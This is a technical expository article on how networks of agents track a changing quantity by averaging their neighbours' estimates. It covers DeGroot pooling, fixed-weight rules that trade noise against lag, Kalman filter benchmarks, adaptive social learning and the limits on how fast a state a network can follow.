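# Tracking a changing quantity by averaging neighbours' estimates

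## Averaging estimates of a fixed quantity, and of a moving one

Social learning is forming opinions from other people's opinions as well as from one's own evidence. Theorists usually model it as a network of agents (people, forecasters or sensors), each of which can see the current estimates of certain others, called its neighbours. In the simplest model, every agent repeatedly replaces its own estimate with an average of its neighbours' estimates. If people's errors are independent, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging cancels much of the error without anyone having to know who is right.

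Most of the classical theory concerns a fixed quantity, but many quantities people care about change, such as prices or the position of a target that a sensor network is following. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023), in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State*, give the example of a student about to look for work who wants to know current wages and learns from recent graduates, who faced the market a little earlier. When the quantity changes, the group has to average many estimates to cancel noise while discounting outdated ones, and these aims conflict.

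Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, describe a literature divided between very simple heuristics, especially averaging, and "implausibly powerful learners" who apply Bayes' rule perfectly. How much worse the simple heuristics do than perfect Bayesian learners depends heavily on whether the quantity changes over time.

### Pools and the DeGroot rule

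"Averaging opinions" can mean averaging probabilities or averaging numbers. A linear opinion pool does the former. If forecaster i reports a probability distribution pᵢ(θ) for the unknown quantity θ, the pool of k forecasters is

p(θ) = λ₁p₁(θ) + λ₂p₂(θ) + … + λₖpₖ(θ),

where the weights λ are never negative and add up to 1. Take one forecaster who is nearly sure that the answer is 10 and another who is nearly sure that it is 20. Their equal-weight pool has two humps, one at each number, and almost no probability at 15. If the same forecasters give point estimates, meaning single numbers, the average is just 15, and it carries no trace of how sure anyone was. The two operations do agree about the centre, since the mean of a pool is the same weighted average of the forecasters' means. From here on every estimate is a point estimate.

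The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 that the members of a group could pool their opinions over and over. In the version for point estimates, an agent's new estimate is a weighted average of its neighbours' last estimates, with weights that never change. Stack everyone's estimates at time t in a column x(t), and put the weights in a square table W, with the weight that agent i gives to agent j in row i and column j. Each row adds up to 1, and the DeGroot rule is

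x(t) = W x(t−1).

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) includes a three-person network small enough to follow by hand. Ann, as she is called here, gives half her weight to Bo and half to Cy, Bo copies Ann, and Cy copies Bo, so the rows of W are (0, ½, ½), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Suppose their initial guesses for the depth of a lake are 10, 20 and 30 metres.

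| Round | Ann | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 8 | 17.5 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Limit | 18 | 18 | 18 |

We can find the 18 without running the rounds by finding three shares, adding up to 1, such that the weighted total of the estimates is the same after a round as before it. Ann's old estimate enters the next round only through Bo, who copies it whole, so Ann's share must equal Bo's. Cy's old estimate enters only through Ann, at half weight, so Cy's share is half of Ann's. The shares are therefore 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 18. Golub and Jackson call these shares the agents' influence. Cy's estimate counts half as much as Ann's or Bo's only because of who listens to whom.

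Agreement is not guaranteed. If Cy copies Ann instead of Bo, with the same starting guesses, the estimates alternate forever between 25, 10, 10 and 10, 25, 25. If a chain of attention leads from every agent to every other, the group reaches a consensus from any starting point exactly when the lengths of the closed loops in the network have no common divisor greater than 1. The original network meets this condition because it has a loop of two (Ann, Bo) and a loop of three (Ann, Cy, Bo), whereas every loop in the altered one has length two. When such chains connect all the agents, it is enough that one agent gives some weight to its own previous estimate.

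### When the consensus is right

A group can agree on a wrong number. Suppose each agent's starting estimate is the true value plus an independent error with variance σ². The consensus is the influence-weighted average of those starting estimates, so the variance of its error is σ² times the sum of the squared influences. For Ann, Bo and Cy that is 0.36σ², slightly more than the σ²/3 a plain average would give.

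Golub and Jackson prove that, as the group grows, the consensus converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero. The variance formula shows why. Influences add up to 1, so the sum of their squares lies between the square of the largest influence and the largest influence itself. The sum therefore goes to zero exactly when the largest influence does.

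One hub is enough to break the condition. Suppose a group of n people has one hub, and the other n−1 exchange estimates only with the hub. Everyone repeatedly replaces their estimate with the equally weighted average of their own last estimate and their neighbours'. When links are two-way and people weight their neighbours equally, a person's influence is their number of neighbours, counting themselves, divided by the total over everyone. The hub has n neighbours and each of the others has 2, so the hub's influence is n/(3n−2), which approaches one third as n grows. The variance of the consensus error therefore stays above σ²/9 however many people join.

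How quickly a group agrees does not determine how accurate its estimate is. If everyone adopts one person's estimate, the group agrees in one round and has the same error as that person.

It is a little surprising that the rule works so well. The first round of averaging is sound, and it follows Bayes' rule if the weights match the precision of each signal and the errors are normal. In later rounds, the agents keep averaging as if each round brought independent evidence, when they are receiving the same few signals again through their neighbours. With a fixed quantity and no dominant agent, the effect of this mistake disappears in a large group. Dasaratha and colleagues point out that the mistake is harmful when the quantity moves.

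### Letting the quantity move

Call the quantity the state, and write θ(t) for its value in period t. The standard assumption is that

θ(t) = ρθ(t−1) + ν(t).

The persistence ρ is the share of last period's state that carries over to this one. The innovation ν(t) is a random change with mean zero, independent from period to period, and its variance is set to 1 to fix the units. The state θ could be, for example, the gap between this month's wage and its long-run average. With ρ below 1, the gap tends to close, and its long-run variance is 1/(1−ρ²). With ρ equal to 1, the state is a random walk and has no tendency to return to zero. Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz (2017), in *Social Learning in a Changing World*, study the random walk, and Dasaratha and colleagues allow both cases.

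In each period every agent also gets a private signal sᵢ(t) = θ(t) + ηᵢ(t), a noisy reading of the current state. The error ηᵢ(t) has mean zero and variance σ², and is independent across agents and periods. The signal's precision is 1/σ². An agent does well if its error variance, the expected squared gap between its estimate and the current state, is small.

Agents also see their neighbours' estimates one period late, so in period t even perfect estimates would only give the state in period t−1. The delay doesn't matter if the quantity is fixed. If it moves, an estimate a of last period's state becomes ρa as an estimate of this period's, and its error variance goes from E to ρ²E + 1. The old error shrinks a little, but the innovation, which no neighbour could have known about, adds 1 to the variance.

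All comparisons between rules assume persistence ρ = 0.9, innovation variance 1, signals with error variance σ² = 2 (precision 0.5), and a very large network in which everyone sees everyone. The long-run variance of the state is then 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and a shock loses half its effect in six to seven periods.

Under the unmodified DeGroot rule with equal weights, each agent reports its private signal in period 0 and averages everyone's reports in period 1. Because the network is very large, the errors cancel and every agent's estimate equals θ(0). That estimate would stay correct if the quantity were fixed. But an average of identical numbers is that same number, so the agents still hold θ(0) in every later period, while the state moves. The expected squared gap between θ(0) and θ(t) is 2(1−ρᵗ)/(1−ρ²). Since the agents know that the state tends to drift back towards zero, they could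 instead multiply the consensus by 0.9 every period, which would reduce the error variance to (1−ρ²ᵗ)/(1−ρ²).

| Period | Error variance, consensus left as it is | Error variance, consensus multiplied by 0.9 each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 4.31 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 6.86 | 4.62 |
| Long run | 10.53 | 5.26 |

By period 2 the consensus, left unchanged, is no better than one raw private signal, which has error variance 2. From period 7 on, it is worse than guessing zero. Discounting prevents this, but the agents still end up knowing only the long-run average. This is the most favourable network possible, where consensus takes a single round. Ann, Bo and Cy still disagreed by more than a metre after eight rounds, and by then only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the original state would have remained.

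Engineers who design sensor networks face the same problem. Kia, Van Scoy and colleagues (2018), in *Tutorial on Dynamic Average Consensus*, explain that static averaging uses the signals only as starting values, whereas a method that tracks changing signals must keep receiving them as inputs. Restarting the averaging each time new readings arrive can fail, because averaging across a sparse network takes time and each restart discards the group's progress. In their simulation, six agents on a one-way ring sampled a sine wave of randomly changing frequency and phase every two seconds. The restarted averaging did not have time to converge before the next sample, while an algorithm that kept a memory of earlier rounds followed the average closely. These agents were tracking the average of their readings rather than a hidden state behind the readings, but restarting causes the same difficulty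 in both cases. A more promising approach is for each agent to mix a fresh private signal into every round of averaging.

### Three yardsticks for the running example

How small an error variance should anyone hope for? Three simple agents mark out the range.

The worst-placed agent has no neighbours and no memory, and reports its private signal as its estimate. Its error variance is σ², which is 2.0. (If it also knew that the state hovers around zero with variance 5.26, it could shade its reading towards zero and get 1/(0.19 + 0.5), about 1.45. The yardstick is for an agent with no such prior opinion, which is also how Dasaratha and colleagues set up their main calculations.)

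That agent does far better with a memory, even if it communicates with no one. Its best method is the Kalman filter, which estimates recursively. Lall's *The Kalman filter* splits each cycle into a time update and a measurement update. Let E be the error variance of the agent's estimate at the end of a period.

1. Time update. The agent multiplies its last estimate by 0.9 to forecast the new state. The forecast has error variance P = ρ²E + 1 = 0.81E + 1.
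2. Measurement update. The agent combines the forecast with its new signal. The two errors are independent, so the best combination weights each by its precision, and the precisions add: 1/E = 1/P + 1/σ².

After a while the agent reaches a steady state, in which E is the same at the end of each period. Putting the steps together gives the whole filter in one line:

E = 1 / [1/(0.81E + 1) + 1/2].

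Clearing the fractions leaves 0.405E² + 0.69E − 1 = 0, and the positive root is E = (−0.69 + √2.0961)/0.81 = 0.936. Koski (2013), in *Kalman Filtering*, instead writes the steady-state condition for the forecast's error variance P, which with these numbers is P² − 0.62P − 2 = 0. This gives P = 1.758, and combining that forecast with a signal of error variance 2 gives 2 × 1.758/(2 + 1.758) = 0.936 again. The agent puts a weight of 0.47 on the new signal and 0.53 on the forecast. Starting from a single raw signal, its error variance settles quickly, from 2.00 to 1.13, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.94.

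All this takes one stored number. The last estimate sums up every earlier signal, so the agent never has to look further back.

The third agent knows last period's state exactly. Its forecast 0.9θ(t−1) misses only the innovation, so the forecast has error variance 1. Adding its own signal, with precision ½, gives

1/(1 + 1/σ²) = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.667,

with weight 2/3 on the forecast and 1/3 on the signal. This is the last-state benchmark, and Frongillo and colleagues use the equivalent formula for the random walk as their standard of success in large groups. It is a floor because of the delay. Once an agent knows θ(t−1), nothing else that happened up to period t−1 tells it anything more about θ(t), so the most that its neighbours' old estimates could ever do is reveal θ(t−1). Without the delay the floor would be zero, since a very large group could average its current signals and know θ(t)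 itself.

| Agent | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Own signal only | 2.0 |
| Own signals and memory, no neighbours | 0.936 |
| Last period's state known exactly, plus own signal | 0.667 |

Memory alone reduces the error variance from 2.0 to 0.936, about four fifths of the way to the benchmark of 0.667. A network can therefore reduce the error variance of an agent with a good memory by at most 29%. This margin depends on persistence. When ρ = 0, the past is useless, so the lone agent already reaches 0.667 and neighbours add nothing. When ρ = 1, the equation for E becomes E² + E − 2 = 0, so the lone agent's error variance is exactly 1, and perfect neighbours would cut it by a third. The benchmark is 0.667 for every ρ, because an agent who knows θ(t−1) can multiply it by ρ without adding error.

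Neighbours matter much more to an agent without a memory of its own, like the student in the job market, because they are its only way to get below 2.0. If neighbours published their raw signals, agents could easily reach the benchmark. The average of a very large number of last period's signals is θ(t−1), so each agent would only have to combine that average with its own new signal. But agents see their neighbours' estimates instead, and each estimate already mixes a new signal with older opinions.

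## Fixed weights: how a group follows a moving state and how far it lags

The simplest repair to the DeGroot rule is to let every agent mix a fresh private signal into its average each period, with weights that still never change. Frongillo and colleagues call this the fixed-response model and write it in one line for the whole group:

y(t) = A m(t) + P y(t−1).

Here y(t) is the column of everyone's estimates in period t, and m(t) is the column of everyone's private signals. A is a square table with agent i's own-signal weight in the i-th diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. P holds the weights on neighbours' estimates from last period, laid out like the DeGroot table W, with a zero wherever one agent cannot see another. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights on its own signal and its neighbours' estimates add up to 1. If A is zero, the model reduces to the DeGroot rule.

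Their state is a random walk. When ρ is below 1, agents discount old estimates by ρ, and the rule becomes y(t) = A m(t) + ρP y(t−1). Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy now follow a moving state instead of the lake, each with own-signal weight 0.46. Then every diagonal entry of A is 0.46. Ann splits the other 0.54 equally between Bo and Cy, so her row of P is (0, 0.27, 0.27).

### How errors travel through the network

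Subtract the current state from both sides of the rule. Because each agent's weights add up to 1, its error breaks into three parts:

- the noise in its own new signal, times its own-signal weight;
- its neighbours' errors from last period, times ρ and the weights in P;
- the innovation ν(t), times the total weight on neighbours.

These parts are independent of one another, so their variances and covariances add. Let C(t) be the table with each agent's error variance on the diagonal and the covariances between agents' errors everywhere else. Let T be the diagonal table of signal error variances, and let 1 stand for a column of ones. Then

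C(t) = A²T + P11ᵀPᵀ + ρ²P C(t−1)Pᵀ.

Frongillo and colleagues derive this for ρ = 1 and any innovation variance. The term A²T is private noise, which is diagonal because agents' signal errors are independent. The innovation term P11ᵀPᵀ also has off-diagonal entries, because everyone who relies on old estimates misses the same innovation in the same direction. Averaging over more neighbours therefore does not remove this error. The last term is old error, which shrinks a little as it passes through the network.

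Their steady-state theorem has one condition: every agent must put some weight on its own signal. Then C(t) converges to a single table C, which solves the recursion when we put C on both sides, and the starting estimates have no influence on it. The reason is that an agent's weights on its neighbours add up to 1 minus its own-signal weight. Each pass through P therefore shrinks old errors at least by the factor γ, which is 1 minus the smallest own-signal weight in the group, and whatever people believed at the start fades geometrically. (The printed proof defines γ with the largest own-signal weight. That is a slip, since the agent who listens least to its own signal sets the bound, but the theorem survives it.)

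The condition is stronger than necessary. An agent who ignores its own signal but copies a neighbour who uses a signal also settles into a constant error variance. But if a set of agents listen only to one another and none of them uses a signal, their error variance on a random walk rises by 1 every period once they agree.

### Noise against lag

Now take the running example, and let everyone use the same own-signal weight w and spread the rest evenly over the very large group. Private noise cancels out of the group average. What remains is an error with variance B, which must satisfy B = (1−w)²(ρ²B + 1) in the steady state. An individual has that same error plus the noise of its own latest signal, which gives

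error variance = w²σ² + (1−w)²/(1−ρ²(1−w)²).

The noise term w²σ² grows with w. The other term, lag, comes from relying on out-of-date estimates and falls as w grows.

| Own-signal weight w | Noise | Lag | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.263 | 5.263 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 2.355 | 2.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 1.329 | 1.409 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.694 | 0.917 |
| 0.46 | 0.423 | 0.382 | 0.805 |
| 0.6 | 0.720 | 0.184 | 0.904 |
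| 0.8 | 1.280 | 0.041 | 1.321 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |

At w = 0.1 the agents would do better to rely on their own raw signals, which have error variance 2.0, than to communicate. Noise contributes only 0.02 to the error variance of their estimates, but the estimates lag so far behind the state that the total exceeds 2.0. The two methods are equally accurate at a weight of about 0.13. A lone agent running a Kalman filter has error variance 0.936, and the group does better than that only if w is between about 0.32 and 0.62.

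An agent who knows last period's state reaches the last-state benchmark of 0.667 by putting a weight of 1/3 on its fresh signal. When everybody in the network uses that weight, they get 0.917, barely better than the lone filter. They use their neighbours' average in place of last period's state, and that average lags because the neighbours also put only a third of their weight on fresh signals.

The best common weight, about 0.46, gives an error variance of 0.805, which is 14% below the lone filter's but still 21% above the last-state benchmark. Frongillo and colleagues prove that no fixed weights of this kind can close the gap to that benchmark. Setting the weight too low raises the error more than setting it too high. A weight 0.2 below the best one gives about 1.12, and a weight 0.2 above it gives about 1.00. If the signals were four times as noisy (σ² = 8), the best weight would drop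 to about 0.275 and the error variance would be 1.52.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few neighbours. For a group of n agents who all see one another, the lag term in the formula is multiplied by 1 + ρ²w²σ²/n to account for the noise left after averaging n signals. With the weight tuned for each group size, the error variance is 0.936 for one agent (the Kalman filter again), 0.870 for two, 0.818 for ten and 0.805 for an unlimited number. Frongillo and colleagues give the same calculation for a random walk with signal variance 1, where the benchmark is 0.5. Two agents reach an error variance of 0.585 with a weight of 0.60, and as the group grows the variance falls only to 0.550, with a weight of 0.59.

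### How old the group's information is

If we unroll the rule for the group average Y(t), it turns out to be a weighted history of the state:

Y(t) = w [θ(t) + (1−w)ρθ(t−1) + (1−w)²ρ²θ(t−2) + …].

Given the state k periods ago, the best forecast of the current state is ρᵏθ(t−k). The group average is a weighted sum of these forecasts, with weight w(1−w)ᵏ on the forecast based on the state k periods ago. The weights add up to 1, and the average age of the information is (1−w)/w periods. That is 9 periods at w = 0.1, 2 at w = 1/3, and about 1.2 at the best weight, 0.46.

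The lag term follows from the same history. When a shock hits the state, the group average picks up a fraction w of it at once, because everyone's new signal reflects it. After k periods, the average is still missing a fraction (1−w)ᵏ⁺¹ of what remains of the shock. At w = 0.46, the missing fraction is 54% in the period of the shock, then 29%, 16% and 9%. At w = 0.1, it is still 48% six periods after the shock, when the shock itself has shrunk by nearly half. Squaring the missing amounts and summing them over all past shocks gives (1−w)²/(1−ρ²(1−w)²), as before.

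One might expect a sparse network to lag further behind than a dense one, since news has to pass through more hands. With a common own-signal weight it doesn't. Everyone puts weight w on a signal centred on the current state, and so do all their neighbours, so every agent's estimate is centred on the same weighted history whoever listens to whom. The lag term is 0.382 for Ann, Bo and Cy, just as it is for the unlimited crowd. What a sparse network does worse is cancel noise. Ann, who averages two neighbours, ends up with an error variance of 0.87, while Bo and Cy, who each copy one person, get 0.92 and 0.93. All three are still a little better off than the lone filter. (If own-signal weights differ, lags differ too, and who listens to whom begins to matter for them.)

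If everyone in the large group first reports a raw signal and then uses w = 0.46 from period 1 on, the error variance is 0.715 in period 1. It rises to 0.784 in period 2 and 0.800 in period 3, and settles at 0.805. More communication makes the estimates worse because the neighbours' estimates are pure signals only in period 1.

### Why shrinking weights fail on a moving state

When the quantity is fixed, a constant weight is wasteful, because the weight on each new signal should shrink as evidence accumulates. A lone agent does best by taking the plain average of all its signals so far. It can do this by giving weight 1/(t+1) to its signal in period t, counting from 0, and the rest to its previous estimate.

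Wang and Chazelle (2016), in *Gaussian Learning-Without-Recall in a Dynamic Social Network*, prove a similar result for a network whose links keep changing. Each agent remembers only its current belief, a normal distribution. In each period it receives noisy messages from some of the others, and occasionally one from the truth. Each message adds the same amount to the agent's precision, so the next one counts for less. If every agent receives a message from the truth at least once in every interval of some fixed length, all of them converge on the truth with probability 1. The guaranteed speed of convergence falls as agents listen to more sources, because a message from a badly informed peer raises an agent's confidence as much as a message from the truth does, and so leaves less weight for later messages from the truth.

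The table applies shrinking and constant weights to the large group of the running example. In the columns for a fixed quantity, there are no innovations and ρ is 1.

| Period | Fixed quantity, w = 1/(t+1) | Fixed quantity, w = 0.46 | Moving state, w = 1/(t+1) | Moving state, w = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.423 | 0.757 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.423 | 1.345 | 0.805 |
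| 9 | 0.020 | 0.423 | 2.061 | 0.805 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.423 | 3.221 | 0.805 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.423 | 5.263 | 0.805 |

When the quantity is fixed, the shrinking weight drives the error to zero, while the constant weight keeps adding the same amount of private noise every period. When the state moves, the constant weight does better. The shrinking weight counts every past period equally, so the average age of the group's information is t/2 and keeps growing. By period 9 the group does worse than agents who report raw signals, and in the long run its estimates are no more informative than the state's long-run average. If the state followed a random walk, the group's error would grow without limit.

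Acemoglu, Nedić and Ozdaglar (2008), in *Convergence of Rule-of-Thumb Learning Rules in Social Networks*, study both kinds of weight on a random walk, in any network where a chain of attention links everyone to everyone. Their agents first average their own and their neighbours' last estimates, then move by a fraction α of the gap between their own signal and their own last estimate. As long as the fractions α add up to infinity over time, so that nobody stops responding to new signals too soon, every agent's estimate is unbiased in the long run. This is a weak guarantee, because an estimate can be right on average and still be far from the state in every period.

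If the innovations persist, a constant α keeps the long-run error variance below ασ² + 1/α, with the innovation variance set to 1. This bound has the same shape as the curve in w, because a small α makes the lag term 1/α large and a large α lets in noise. The bound is loose because it covers every connected network. With σ² = 2, its minimum is 2.83, at α = 0.71, which is only slightly below the error variance of 3 for an agent that just repeats its latest signal. That variance includes the effect of delay, since in this model the signal is already a period old when the agent uses it.

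The other case is a state whose changes die out. Here the error does go to zero under a shrinking α, provided that the innovation variance falls to zero faster than α does. The paper's explanation is that the state eventually more or less stabilises, so the group is in effect estimating a fixed quantity. The condition also allows some states that never stabilise. Suppose the innovations are normally distributed with variance 1/k in period k. These variances add up to infinity, so the state doesn't converge. Yet with α equal to 1/√k, the ratio of the variance to α still goes to zero, and so does the group's error. With α equal to 1/k, the ratio stays at 1, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the error vanishes.

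The choice between constant and shrinking weights depends on whether the agents expect the state to settle. If they choose shrinking weights and the state keeps moving, their estimates fall further and further behind it. Constant weights avoid this, but if the state does settle, they leave a fixed error from noise, which is 0.423 in the table.

### The same trade-off when agents pool beliefs

Engineers have studied a version of this problem in which agents decide which of a few hypotheses is true, rather than estimate a number. Each agent holds a belief, which is a probability for each hypothesis. In the traditional method, each agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule on its own new data, then takes a weighted geometric average of its neighbours' updated beliefs.

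The method adds up evidence in the logarithm of the ratio between two hypotheses' probabilities. If each period adds evidence x on average, the log ratio is about Tx after T periods. If the truth then switches, the agent needs another T periods of contrary evidence to become undecided again. Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, call such agents stubborn. They simulated ten agents forecasting the weather and changed the true state from sunny to rainy at step 200. The agents' beliefs began to move only around step 350, settled on "cloudy", which was also wrong, and reached "rainy" only around step 550.

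The remedy is to raise the old belief to the power 1−δ and the likelihood of the new data to the power δ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, before multiplying them. In logarithms this is

new log ratio = weighted average over neighbours of [(1−δ) × old log ratio + δ × new evidence].

This is very nearly the fixed-response rule, with δ as the own-signal weight, except that neighbours pass on their beliefs after this period's update rather than a period late. The weight on old evidence is now multiplied by 1−δ each period. After a switch, the expected log ratio returns to zero, where the agents are undecided, in about 0.69/δ periods (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). That is roughly 7 periods for δ = 0.1 and 69 for δ = 0.01, however long the weather had been sunny before. In the simulation the adaptive agents reacted almost at once. Bordignon and colleagues prove that the time needed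 to get close to full accuracy is also proportional to 1/δ when δ is small, and that it depends on the size of the earlier mistake only through its logarithm.

The adaptive method is less accurate than the traditional one when the true hypothesis stays fixed. Its probability of choosing a wrong hypothesis levels off at a positive value, while the traditional method's goes to zero. As δ decreases, that value falls roughly as e^(−Φ/δ), where the constant Φ depends on how informative the agents' data are. Halving δ doubles the time to adapt but, to leading order, squares the error probability.

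Group size helps more here than in the running example. If N agents have equally informative, independent data and equal influence, Φ is N times what one agent would have, so a larger group can use a larger δ and be both quick and accurate. But accuracy here is measured over long stretches in which the truth doesn't move, and the wait after a switch is counted separately. A state that takes a new shock every period has no such stretches, so lag always adds to the error variance.

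Agents' confidence is not a reliable measure of how well they decide. Bordignon and colleagues also consider a version that discounts the old belief but gives the new data full weight, and it yields exactly the same decisions with far more extreme beliefs. In *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning*, Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues (2026) object more generally to the common practice of judging performance by how fast belief in wrong hypotheses vanishes, because raising all beliefs to a higher power can increase that speed by any amount without improving a single decision. They measure the probability of error instead. For a fixed truth with two hypotheses and normally distributed data, they find that the ratio between an agent's error probability and that of an ideal Bayesian with everyone's data does not converge to 1, so pooling falls short of the ideal even when the state doesn't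 change.

In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, agents converge on a fixed truth even if they all use different pooling rules and change them from period to period. For drifting states, they point to the adaptive method.

The adaptive method assumes that each agent knows what its data would look like under each hypothesis. *Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* (Carpentiero, Bordignon and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and lets the link between data and hypotheses drift as well. The agents keep re-estimating this link from labelled examples, using step sizes that stay constant for the same reason that δ does. After each change, the error probability falls geometrically to a floor, and the guaranteed bound on that floor is proportional to δ and the step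 sizes. This bound is much looser than the exponential law for agents who know their models, but the problem is harder. Smaller values of δ and the step sizes again lower the floor but increase the time needed to reach it.

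## How fast a state a network can follow

Some states grow instead of settling. Early in an epidemic, for example, each week's infections are a multiple of the previous week's. Old errors grow along with such a state, so a network keeps up only if its averaging shrinks errors faster than the state's growth enlarges them. It also matters which agents have signals, since often only a few do, or each agent sees only part of the state.

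### A test for bounded error

Let the state follow θ(t) = aθ(t−1) + ν(t). The factor a is the persistence ρ under a new letter, because it may now exceed 1. Agents use the fixed-response rule and multiply old estimates by a, and an agent without a signal has own-signal weight 0. If e(t) is the column of everyone's errors and η(t) the column of signal errors, the three parts of the error are now

e(t) = aP e(t−1) + Aη(t) − P1ν(t).

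The last two terms add new errors of constant size each period. Whether the total stays bounded depends on how repeated multiplication by aP changes the old errors.

If we multiply a column of numbers by the same table many times, it eventually shrinks or grows by a steady factor per round. The table's spectral radius, r for short, is the largest factor that any starting column can produce. With no negative weights, the error variances stay bounded exactly when

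a × r < 1.

If ar is below 1, the effect of each past shock fades geometrically. For the converse, we can use the method that found the consensus of Ann, Bo and Cy, and choose shares for which the weighted total of the old errors is multiplied by ar each period. The shared innovations keep adding to this total, so if ar is 1 or more, its variance grows without limit.

A state with *a* below 1 always passes the test, because *r* is never above 1. A random walk passes if a chain of attention leads from every agent to someone who uses a signal.

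Suppose ten agents average everyone equally, and only one of them has a signal, to which it gives weight 0.5. If all ten old errors equal 1, nine agents keep an error of 1 and the informed agent's error falls to 0.5, so the average falls to 0.95. The spectral radius is therefore 0.95, and a must stay below 1/0.95, or about 1.053. Even if the informed agent used only its signal, the limit would rise only to 1.11. In a group of a thousand with one informed agent at weight 0.5, the limit would be 1.0005.

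The problem is that every agent gives the informed agent a weight of only one tenth. If the other nine instead copy the informed agent's last estimate, and it gives equal weight to its signal and its own last estimate, the spectral radius falls to 0.5 and a can be anything below 2. The table gives the error variance of an uninformed agent under both arrangements, with innovation variance 1 and σ² = 2.

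| Factor a | Everyone averages everyone | Everyone copies the informed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.73 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 2.00 |
| 1.03 | 23.6 | 2.08 |
| 1.05 | 201 | 2.14 |
| 1.06 | no limit | 2.17 |

The network's shape did not affect the lag when everyone had a signal and put the same weight on their own, but here it determines whether the group can follow the state at all.

### Network tracking capacity

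A state may have several components, such as a target's position and velocity. A matrix F then replaces the factor a, and an agent may measure only some components. In *Networked estimation under information constraints*, Khan and Jadbabaie (2011) study agents who communicate once per period. Neighbours share their estimates and raw measurements. Each agent averages the estimates, corrects the average towards the measurements from its neighbourhood, and multiplies by F to forecast the next state.

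They define the network tracking capacity C as the size of the most unstable F that the network can follow with bounded error. Size here means the two-norm, the largest factor by which a table can lengthen any column of numbers in one step. Let W hold the averaging weights, whose rows add up to 1, D what each neighbourhood can measure, and B how strongly each agent responds to those measurements. Old errors pass through W − BD and then through F, so

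C = 1 / (smallest two-norm of W − BD that the network allows).

Without observations, D is zero and W − BD reduces to W. Averaging can remove disagreement but not an error that everyone shares, so the smallest possible norm is 1, and C is also 1. If the measurements in each neighbourhood together reveal the whole state in one period, every agent can discard all old estimates, which makes W − BD zero and C infinite. This happens, for example, when all agents are linked to each other and their measurements together reveal the state in one period.

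Khan and Jadbabaie prove that the network can follow any F smaller than C, but it may also be able to follow a larger one, because a table with a large two-norm can have a small spectral radius. Take three agents in a line, where only the agent at one end has a signal. The middle agent receives that signal directly, and the far agent receives only the middle agent's estimate. The formula gives C = √2. If the far agent copies the middle agent's last estimate and multiplies it by a, the spectral radius is zero and the errors are bounded for every a. The errors can still be large. With a = 2 and σ² = 2, the error variance is 9 for the middle agent's forecast and 37 for the far agent's.

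The infinite cases depend on sharing raw measurements. In the filter of *Consensus+Innovations Distributed Kalman Filter with Optimized Gains* (Das and Moura, 2016), neighbours exchange only estimates. Das and Moura derive a similar capacity and state that it is infinite if all agents are linked or if each agent sees the whole state. The second claim is right, but the first does not follow from their formula. An agent that cannot see some component of the state must take it entirely from old estimates, and with N agents the norm then cannot fall below 1/√N. The formula therefore gives a capacity of at most √N, even when all agents are linked.

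Estimates have an advantage over measurements in sparse networks because they carry information further than one link. *On the genericity properties in networked estimation* (Doostmohammadian and Khan, 2012) shows that if agents share only measurements, each one needs a direct link to every agent whose reading is essential for reconstructing the state. If they share estimates, a chain of links is enough, and even an agent with no signal can follow the whole state, provided that the pattern of zeros in F does not force F to be singular. The paper also proves that if the zeros do force F to be singular, sharing estimates cannot make the full state observable to every agent, even if everyone is linked. But in the next period the state's own dynamics erase the part that the proof shows to be unobservable, so the error may stay bounded anyway.

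### The smallest eigenvalue, not the spectral gap

Shahrampour, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie (2013), in *Online Learning of Dynamic Parameters in Social Networks*, return to a single number that everyone observes with noise. Links are two-way, and two neighbours give each other the same weight. Their private-signal rule is

new forecast = a × [average of neighbours' forecasts + α × (own signal − own forecast)],

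where the average includes the agent's own forecast and α is between 0 and 1. Their shared-signal rule puts the neighbours' average signal in place of the agent's own signal.

Under both rules, old errors pass through a(W − αI), which is the averaging table with α subtracted from each diagonal entry. An eigenvalue of a table is a factor by which it rescales some particular column without otherwise changing it. The eigenvalues of W run from 1 down to some smallest value λ, which is above −1, and subtracting α shifts them all down by α. The best α centres them around zero, so that none is larger in size than (1−λ)/2. Agents can therefore keep their errors bounded only if

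|a| < 2/(1−λ).

The bound is tight, since some α works for every a below it and none works above it.

The bound does not depend on the spectral gap, which is the distance between the two largest eigenvalues of W and measures how fast disagreement dies out. If every agent gives all agents equal weight, λ is 0 and a must be below 2. If two agents each put weight 0.9 on the other and 0.1 on themselves, λ is −0.8 and the limit is 1.11. Agents who ignore one another have λ = 1 and face no limit. The bound therefore reflects the form of the rule more than the value of communication. The correction subtracts part of an agent's own forecast, even though averaging has already replaced most of that forecast, so a strong correction overshoots. The fixed-response rule doesn't have this problem. When everyone has a signal and uses own-signal weight w, the spectral radius is 1−w, and the agents can follow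 any a if w is large enough.

The other eigenvalues, and with them the gap, affect the size of the error. With innovation variance 1, the average error variance under the private-signal rule is

1/(1 − a²(1−α)²) + (1/N) Σ a²α²σ²/(1 − a²(λᵢ−α)²),

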